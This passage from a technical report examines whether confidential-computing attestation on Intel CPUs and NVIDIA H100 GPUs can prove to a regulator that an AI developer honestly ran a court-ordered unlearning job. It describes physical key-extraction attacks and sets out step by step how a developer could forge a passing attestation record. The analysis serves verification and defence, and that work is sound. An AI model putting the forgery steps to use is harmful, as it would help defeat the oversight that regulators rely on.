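A company that doesn't want to cheat might still do so if its government ordered it to. NVIDIA and Intel are both American, and the US government already presses NVIDIA hard over who gets its chips. *Nvidia slashes list of authorized customers in Asia* (Morales, 2026) relays a report that the company cut its customer list, sent out field inspectors and telephoned buyers after US government pressure over smuggling. *What Isn't NVIDIA Telling?* (Kahan, 2026), a Hebrew article published in November on the Israeli news site ynet, reports a US congressman's account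 of private talks with the company. He said its representatives had admitted that NVIDIA can track the location of its AI chips, contrary to its public position. The article adds that Washington is advancing a law to require tracking and verification.

Neither report involves a false attestation, and checking where chips go is very different from forging evidence about a training run. But a government that can order the first could try to order the second, and a foreign regulator would be unlikely to find out.

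### Honest mistakes

There is much stronger evidence for errors in closed firmware than for dishonesty. Some errors only cause false alarms. For example, NVIDIA's memory repairs made genuine H100s fail attestation. Others could help a developer cheat. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* describes the ÆPIC Leak, a flaw in an Intel processor's internal code that left fragments of private data where other software could read them. An attacker could use it to extract secrets and forge attestations without physical access. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* cites Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's confidential computing and related security technology.

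After an honest mistake, the vendor and the regulator both want the flaw fixed. The vendor can issue a patch, publish new reference values and revoke the affected certificates, and the regulator can reject any machine that still runs the old version. A dishonest vendor would control all of those remedies. A patch also doesn't show whether records signed before it are reliable, so a regulator that learns of a serious flaw may have to replay some runs it had already accepted. Some flaws are in hardware that cannot be changed after manufacture.

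### When Intel passes evidence to NVIDIA

In composite verification, Intel's service forwards the GPU's evidence to NVIDIA's and returns one signed token for both chips. In the standard arrangement, Intel checks only the certificate on NVIDIA's answer and does not examine the GPU's evidence, although it describes the two services as independent verifiers. Intel's sample token includes NVIDIA's findings as fields, so a regulator relying on that token alone would have to trust NVIDIA to judge the GPU's evidence correctly and Intel to copy the findings faithfully.

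Either company can also delay an audit. If NVIDIA's verification service is down, Intel issues no token, and the nonce can expire during a long delay. Intel can instead check the GPU's evidence without calling that service, but it still gets the reference values and revocation status from NVIDIA.

The verification service can also go wrong. While testing Intel's service, CENSUS found a bug, which it reported to Intel and describes as non-malicious. It concluded that a client has to compare the service's token with the original report from the processor. A client that skips this check is trusting an online service instead of the hardware. NVIDIA runs its verification service inside an attested enclave, which should keep intruders out, but NVIDIA decides what code the enclave runs.

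### What the regulator can check without them

The regulator does not have to accept either company's verdict, because it can verify the signatures and compare the measurements on its own computer. CENSUS did this for the Intel side. It used an open-source library to read the report, downloaded certificates and revocation lists from Intel's public service, and followed the certificate chain to Intel's root.

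CENSUS also rebuilt Intel's signing program from its published source code and got the same hash as the official version. In April 2025, it could not do the same for the module that isolates confidential virtual machines. The field that should identify the module's signer was empty, and Intel told CENSUS to expect this when Intel is the signer. The regulator would have to accept the module's hash as given.

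For the GPU, NVIDIA offers a Python verifier that the regulator can run itself, but NVIDIA's *Attestation using Local Verifier* shows that it still contacts the company's reference-value and revocation services. A regulator with no internet connection can keep copies of their data through a product called Trust Outpost, though it needs an agreement with the company first, according to NVIDIA's *Customer-Managed Attestation*. NVIDIA's *Attestation using NRAS (Most Secure)* recommends the online service, NRAS, as the most secure option. That may be sound advice for a hospital with no specialists, but a regulator worried about NVIDIA would have to trust the online service as well.

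NVIDIA also sets the terms of access. It announced that from August 2025 it would require an account key for its attestation services and slow down requests without one. NVIDIA's (2025) terms provide the free tier "as-is" and only for internal testing, development and research, so a regulator enforcing the law would presumably need a commercial licence from the company whose chips it is checking. NVIDIA also collects the internet address behind each request and the GPU's unique identity, so it could learn which machine the regulator was auditing. A dishonest vendor could use that to give the regulator a false answer while giving everyone else true ones. The regulator could protect itself by getting copies of the signed reference lists through other people and comparing them.

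In Intel's sample token, the GPU's certificates last until 9999, but the certificates behind the reference values expire in late 2027. A regulator that may have to defend its decision in court years later should therefore store the certificates, reference lists and revocation responses with the signed record.

### Adding a second source of trust

Several research projects try to reduce dependence on the vendors. In *TrustMee*, Sadri Sinaki, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) built a verifier in which each piece of evidence identifies the code needed to check it. The verifier runs that code in a sealed-off environment and includes the code's hash in its signed result. The regulator can therefore see which code checked the evidence and decide whether to trust that code, instead of relying on hidden software. The researchers still assume that the hardware never signs a false measurement.

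*TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) lets an organisation other than the chip maker vouch for particular machines. The organisation reads a processor's unique number from its attestation evidence, signs a certificate for that number and keeps its own revocation list. The regulator could enrol the developer's server before the run and cancel the enrolment as soon as it heard of a problem, without waiting for Intel to act. On an Intel machine, the extra check took about 5 milliseconds.

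That would stop an outsider from passing off another computer as the enrolled one, but not Intel, which could put the enrolled number into a false certificate. Sakurai trusts the vendor's root from the start. The scheme covers CPUs but not GPUs.

A separate security chip, such as a trusted platform module (TPM), could in principle catch a dishonest processor maker. *CCxTrust* (2024) describes an earlier system that produces a second chain of evidence from a TPM, so that a forger would need to defeat two roots of trust. This helps most if the makers of the processor and the TPM are under different governments. Sakurai objects that TPMs have flaws of their own and can take half a second to sign, though that delay hardly matters in a run of four and a half hours.

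### Accepting the vendors' word

For an ordinary removal order, there is a reasonable case for trusting the vendors. NVIDIA and Intel gain little from helping one developer cheat in one audit, and if anyone found out, hospitals, banks and governments would have reason to stop relying on the two companies' confidential computing products. Regulators also depend on other equipment they did not build, such as shop scales and breathalyzers. The UK AI Security Institute has already used confidential computing in a pilot of safety evaluations with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*.

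Attestation is harder to check than a scale. An inspector can put a known weight on a scale and see whether the reading is right. A regulator can give an H100 a known job too, but a dishonest maker's chip could pass every test and still certify a false run. Independent laboratories can't examine firmware that the maker keeps closed. The chip makers also have some incentive to favor the developers under audit, who are among their most valuable customers. Still, a regulator who suspects the developer and has no particular reason to suspect NVIDIA or Intel can reasonably accept attestation.

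### When the vendor is a party to the dispute

That argument fails if the regulator is auditing the vendor. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists Google, Huawei and NVIDIA among the chip designers that have built or announced some form of confidential computing. Google also trains its own models. If Google ran an unlearning job on its own chips and signed the record with keys it had certified itself, the regulator would have little evidence beyond Google's word.

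Attestation also fails between rival states. A Chinese inspector would have to trust American companies to certify an American developer's run, and an American inspector would have the same problem with Huawei chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates twenty hardware mechanisms for policing AI and finds that those most needed for treaties are the least mature. Commercial attestation still falls well short of what a treaty with a hostile state would need.

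According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, inspectors who distrusted a chip's designer would need the design itself, proof that it contained no back door, and proof that the factory had followed it. To check the factory's work, they could strip a random sample of chips layer by layer and scan each layer under an electron microscope. Modern chips can have up to 100 layers. If the existing chips turned out to be insecure, replacing 4 million H100s, roughly the number of data-centre GPUs that NVIDIA shipped in 2023, would cost $120 billion by the paper's estimate.

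The inspectors would also need reference values that did not come from the vendor. The paper suggests that both sides create them together by simulating a correct start-up inside a confidential computing system. But they would need some other reason to trust that system, or they would face the same problem with it.

### Moving approval from the vendor to the regulator

A footnote in the same paper contains a more direct proposal. Under secure boot, the vendor normally decides which firmware a chip will run. If the vendor is not trusted, the authors think it may be feasible to transfer that decision to a chosen verifier by revoking cryptographic keys. Presumably the chip would then run only firmware signed by the verifier, not firmware signed with the vendor's old key.

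In the example, the regulator could approve one version of the H100's firmware and know that NVIDIA could not substitute another during the audit. That would address the table's rows on firmware signatures and reference values, but not the device certificates, or a back door in the circuits or in start-up code that NVIDIA had permanently fixed in the chip. The regulator would also have to read the firmware before signing it, and NVIDIA does not publish the source code.

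The developer would have the new worry that a regulator with sole power to approve firmware could approve a version that leaked the weights, or refuse to approve any version and leave the chips useless. This is far too much power and effort for one removal order. The parties to a treaty could share the authority. Ansari describes proposals under which a training run could start only after several governments had signed for it. Nobody has built a prototype, and Ansari considers the idea speculative.

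### What replay asks the regulator to trust

A regulator that repeats the run needs no device certificates, revocation lists or online services. It chooses the chip, installs the software and works from the files and hashes that the developer hands over. It does not have to trust these, because an exact replay would expose a false claim.

If the regulator uses its own H100, NVIDIA still supplies the chip, the firmware and CUDA, but cheating would be much harder for NVIDIA than signing one false certificate. The regulator's GPU would have to recognise the job and produce the developer's false weights bit for bit, so those weights would have to reach a machine that the developer does not control. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests buying chips from suppliers the verifier trusts, or running the same computation on devices from several suppliers, which would expose a back door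 that the suppliers had not coordinated. Using several suppliers' devices requires a method such as RepOps, which the developer has to use in the original run.

| What the regulator relies on | Attested record | Replay on its own H100 | Replay on several makers' chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's certificates and reference values | Yes | No | No |
| Correct arithmetic by NVIDIA's chip and software | Yes | Yes | No, unless the makers collude |
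| Intel's signing keys | Yes | No | No |
| Its own reading of the approved program | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Replay shifts some of the burden of trust to the developer, who has to trust the regulator with the weights and the deleted records. In a domestic case, the regulator's staff can face legal penalties for leaks. Rival states have no such law between them, so they would need to run the replay on a cluster that both sides guard.

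## Whether attestation holds when the developer controls the machine

Even if NVIDIA and Intel are honest, a developer could send the regulator a forged record, because the chips that hold the signing keys may be in the developer's building. In autumn 2025, researchers showed how to extract an Intel signing key from a server with less than $1,000 of equipment. The attack requires opening the server, which a developer can do with its own machines.

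### Leaked data and leaked keys

A trusted execution environment can leak data through side channels. *T-time attack analysis*, a post on the forum of the blockchain company Flashbots, describes an example from October 2025. A malicious host with full control of the machine could use timing to recover sensitive information from inside an Intel confidential virtual machine. The researchers demonstrated this on vulnerable software libraries, whose maintainers then released fixes. Intel said it needed to do nothing further.

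In the example, a leak like this would only show the developer its own weights and records, and the signed record would still be true. A leaked signing key is much worse for the regulator, because the developer could use it to sign a false record.

In some designs, leaked data can also lead to a false record. A developer could cheat, for example, by reading the random numbers that an enclave uses to check a GPU's matrix products, or the secret seeds in Weng and colleagues' enclave. PAL\*M is less exposed, because a developer who could read everything in its virtual machine would still need the processor's keys to sign a false record.

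The host might also corrupt the work without stealing a key. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* (2026), a post by an employee of Ritual, a company whose blockchain uses trusted execution environments, describes research on the start-up tables that a host gives to a virtual machine. A malicious table could contain code that changes the virtual machine's private memory, and the processor would then sign a corrupted record with a genuine key. Intel's virtual firmware can include these tables in the start-up measurements if the operator configures it correctly, so the regulator should require an approved value for that measurement.

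### TEE.fail, WireTap and Battering RAM

Researchers published three attacks within a few weeks of each other in autumn 2025. Each uses a device placed between a server's processor and its memory, so the attacker needs physical access to the machine.

WireTap and Battering RAM worked only on servers with DDR4, an older type of memory, according to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD*. The WireTap team extracted an SGX signing key in less than 45 minutes, then forged reports that Intel's verification software accepted. They used one of these reports to join the test network of a blockchain that admitted members based on attestation.

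TEE.fail, disclosed on October 28, extended WireTap to DDR5 memory and to Intel's confidential virtual machines, the kind that PAL\*M uses. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, report the following results:

- The equipment cost under $1,000 on the second-hand market, and they say hobbyists could carry out the attack. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000.
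- They extracted signing keys from Intel machines with the status "UpToDate", Intel's highest trust level.
- With a stolen key, they could sign false reports without any trusted execution environment.
- They passed off a GPU attestation from a different computer as their own. They then ran GPU work with no protection while passing NVIDIA's check.

The attack took about 15 minutes, according to the Ritual employee's post, and one of the forged reports passed at Intel's highest trust level even though it contained nonsensical measurements.

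The AMD result is narrower. On AMD's newest server processors, Chuang and colleagues recovered a key that a program was using inside a confidential virtual machine, not the key the processor uses to sign its own reports. Recovering a program's key would still threaten a system like Atlas, which signs its records with a key generated inside the protected environment.

The Hacker News (2025) reported that there was no evidence of anyone using TEE.fail outside the laboratory. Such evidence would be hard to find, because a forged attestation report looks like a real one.

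### A forged record of the unlearning run

If the developer in the example has extracted a key from one Intel server, it can forge a report. The false report can include the nonce the regulator sent with the removal order, the expected measurement of the approved program, and the correct hashes of the old model and the 52,000 records. The developer can then add the hash of any model it likes, including one that still contains the deleted material.

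The developer also needs evidence from an H100, but a genuine report from an idle one is enough. The false CPU report also covers the NVIDIA driver, which Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* describes as the root of trust for attesting the GPU.

A stolen key works on any computer, so the developer could buy a used server, extract its key and leave the production machines untouched. An inspector who examined those machines would find nothing wrong.

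An outsider attacking a cloud company's server would have to get equipment past guards and cameras, and the people involved might talk. A developer with its own data centre employs the guards, and it can practise on a spare machine for months. Once it has the signing key, it can sign a false record in much less time than the four and a half hours of fine-tuning. The main deterrents are the penalties and the chance that one of the few employees who know about the forgery will report it.

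### What the chip makers promise

In its advisory on the attack, *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel says the research does not change its position that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. It lists fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and Xeon 6 as affected. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel has also indicated it cannot fix the memory encryption with a microcode update, so they expect the weakness to remain in existing processors. AMD also considers the attack out of scope and planned no fix.

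*NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) was published two months before TEE.fail was disclosed. It lists protection against "basic physical attacks" as a goal, so that devices on the PCIe or DDR memory connection should not be able to leak data or code. It excludes "sophisticated physical attacks" and leaves protection of the virtual machine's memory to the CPU makers. TEE.fail used a device on the DDR connection, so it seems to be one of the attacks that NVIDIA wants to prevent. But NVIDIA relies on Intel and AMD to prevent it, and they exclude this kind of attack from those they protect against.

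NVIDIA's reason for leaving the GPU's own memory unencrypted may still be sound, since none of the three attacks read that memory. But the developer can forge the record without reading it, using a false report from the CPU.

Future chips could make keys harder to steal. One research programme aims to build a signing device that regenerates its key from tiny physical variations in the silicon instead of storing it. Probing the chip tends to destroy those variations. The programme is expected to take four years, so it won't help with a removal order now.

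### Tying a GPU to one virtual machine

TEE.fail's GPU result depended partly on a report from a different computer. In July 2026, engineers at Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA published a revised draft of a common format for combined results from Intel virtual machines and NVIDIA GPUs on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues, 2026) includes an optional field that records whether all the parts are provably bound to one another, as "true", "false" or "unknown".

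The field lets a verification service report on the binding, but it doesn't create one. The draft is also a work in progress, and it assumes that GPUs don't share confidential data with each other over direct links, although training on several GPUs usually requires such sharing.

The TDISP standard could provide a stronger connection. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe it as an option for Blackwell GPUs with a compatible CPU, so it wouldn't help with the H100 in the example.

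A reliable binding would stop a developer from using a GPU report from another machine. But if the evidence for the binding is in the CPU's report, a developer with the CPU's key can forge that evidence too. The regulator would also need the GPU to sign something that identifies the virtual machine and the result, using a key the developer hasn't stolen. Even then, the GPU would need a way to verify that the virtual machine was genuine.

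### Records signed before a theft

A stolen key also casts doubt on old records, because a signature doesn't prove when it was made. Someone who extracts a key in 2027 can sign a record of a run supposedly completed in 2025.

The regulator can protect itself by noting when it first received each record. If it received the record before the theft, the thief can't have forged it with the stolen key. A public log that outside parties co-sign can serve the same purpose. A record kept only in the developer's files has no such protection, even if it contains a nonce from 2025, because the developer still has that nonce in 2027 and could put it in a forged record.

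Finding out when the theft happened is harder, because the extraction leaves no trace in the records and the machine can still have Intel's highest rating. The regulator can't accept everything signed before October 2025. The affected processors were vulnerable before anyone published an attack on them, and a large AI company could have afforded even $170,000 equipment.

Intel can add the machine's certificate to its revocation list only after somebody discovers the theft, and Nertney notes that a verifier working offline may have out-of-date revocation information. Even up-to-date information wouldn't show which of the machine's earlier records were genuine. The regulator could reject them all and lose the genuine ones, or accept those from before a certain date and rely on its estimate of when the key leaked.

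Intel could in principle revoke every affected processor, but that would shut out honest users of nearly all its current confidential virtual machines. Since Intel considers the attack out of scope, it has little reason to do so.

Unlearning runs are especially difficult to recheck. If the regulator doubts an ordinary training run, it may be able to replay it years later from saved files. After a removal order, however, the developer is supposed to delete the unwanted records and the old model once the audit is over. If a key theft comes to light after that, nobody can repeat the run. Before allowing the deletion, the regulator therefore has to decide whether to replay the run.

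### Putting the machine in someone else's building

The regulator could require the developer to rent its servers from a company that keeps customers away from the hardware. Google's data centres, for example, have armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of physical access controls. Dionna Glaze, a former Google engineer quoted by the Ritual employee, argues that ordering staff to steal from customers would make no business sense, because one whistleblower could destroy a multibillion-dollar business.

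In the example, however, the customer would be asking for the tampering, and a large developer may be among the host's most valuable clients. A cloud company would still take a huge risk by tampering with a run for one removal order, so hosting is an improvement. But the regulator has to trust the host and its staff as well as the chip makers.

The regulator also needs proof that the record came from the host's building. *Mind the Gap* (Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach, 2026) explains that attestation gives evidence of which code is running but not where. Google publishes the firmware for its confidential virtual machines, and anyone can run it on their own Intel server. The resulting report would look like one from Google's cloud, because Google doesn't sign a statement of where the hardware is. A developer could therefore rent a server from Google for appearances and forge the record on its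 own server. Microsoft's Azure adds its own signature, and in 2026 Google was reportedly working on a way to link reports to its machines.

There are several proposals for proving where a machine is or who controls it:

| Method | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsement | The host signs a statement that a processor with a particular identifier belongs to it | Doesn't check the host's software |
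| Data Center Execution Assurance, from *Proof of Cloud* | A security chip that the host vouches for confirms the virtual machine's measurements and the host's software | Harder to install |
| The Proof of Cloud registry, a separate industry project | People check in person that a provider controls the hardware | Somebody has to check every processor |

Intel's method would stop the simplest forgery. Intel signs a certificate that also contains the processor's identifier, so a developer with a key from a used server can't claim the identifier of a machine in Google's building. Sakurai's scheme for enrolling particular processors offers similar protection.

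But a statement of ownership can become outdated. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach note that a dishonest host could take an approved machine out of its building, and the machine would keep passing until the statement expired or the host updated its inventory. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) recommends short lifetimes for this reason, though Intel's software uses five years by default. In the example, a statement that expired after a day would cover the whole run.

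The method is much less useful if the developer owns the data centre, because the statement then only confirms that the party under suspicion has the server. Bronk and colleagues allow someone other than the owner to sign the statement, so the regulator could sign for machines it had inspected.

### Seals and inspection

An inspector could seal the developer's server and return later to check whether anyone had opened it. Sealing alone would not prevent forgery if the developer had already extracted the server's key. Intel's processors allow a factory reset that gives the platform a new identifier, so the inspector could watch the reset, record the new identifier and then seal the case. If the regulator accepted records only under that identifier, it would reject any forged under the old one.

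The seal has to protect the machine all the time, since an attack may take only 15 minutes and a stolen key remains useful afterwards. If inspectors visit once a month and find a broken seal, they have to doubt every record signed since their last visit. Servers also need repairs, so an inspector would have to be present whenever someone opened one.

For the single H100 in the example, the inspector could stay beside the server for the four and a half hours. The inspector would watch the hardware without seeing the weights or the deleted records, which is an advantage over replay. The regulator would have to trust the inspector, and the developer would have to let one in. The earlier run on 1,000 GPUs would need seals on 125 servers for about six weeks, which is a lot of work but probably much cheaper than a second cluster.

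### Replay as a cross-check

Replay can catch a forged record even if the key that signed it can't be trusted. The regulator could collect an attested record for every removal and repeat a random tenth of those runs in full. By the sampling formula, it would have a 10% chance of catching a developer who forged one record, rising to 52% for seven forged records and 90% for 22. A developer caught forging could lose the benefit of every record it has submitted, not only the forged ones.

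The regulator would still have to see the weights and the deleted records in the runs it replays. For a run too large to repeat, the program would also have to sign hashes of the intermediate states, because PAL\*M's record covers only the beginning and end of the run.

An alternative is to run the job at two independent hosting companies and compare the hashes of the new models. To fake a result, a developer would then have to corrupt both hosts or steal keys from both. The regulator wouldn't see the weights, but each extra host is another place from which they could leak. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* notes more generally that adding operators of trusted execution environments makes false results easier to detect but secrets harder to keep. Using two hosts would also double the computation, as a full replay does.

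A failed replay is stronger evidence against a developer with an attested record than against one without. An unattested developer could say it submitted the wrong files by mistake. In an attested run, the approved program is supposed to have hashed the files itself, which leaves a hardware fault, a bug in the program or a forgery as explanations. The regulator can test for the first two by repeating the run on several machines.
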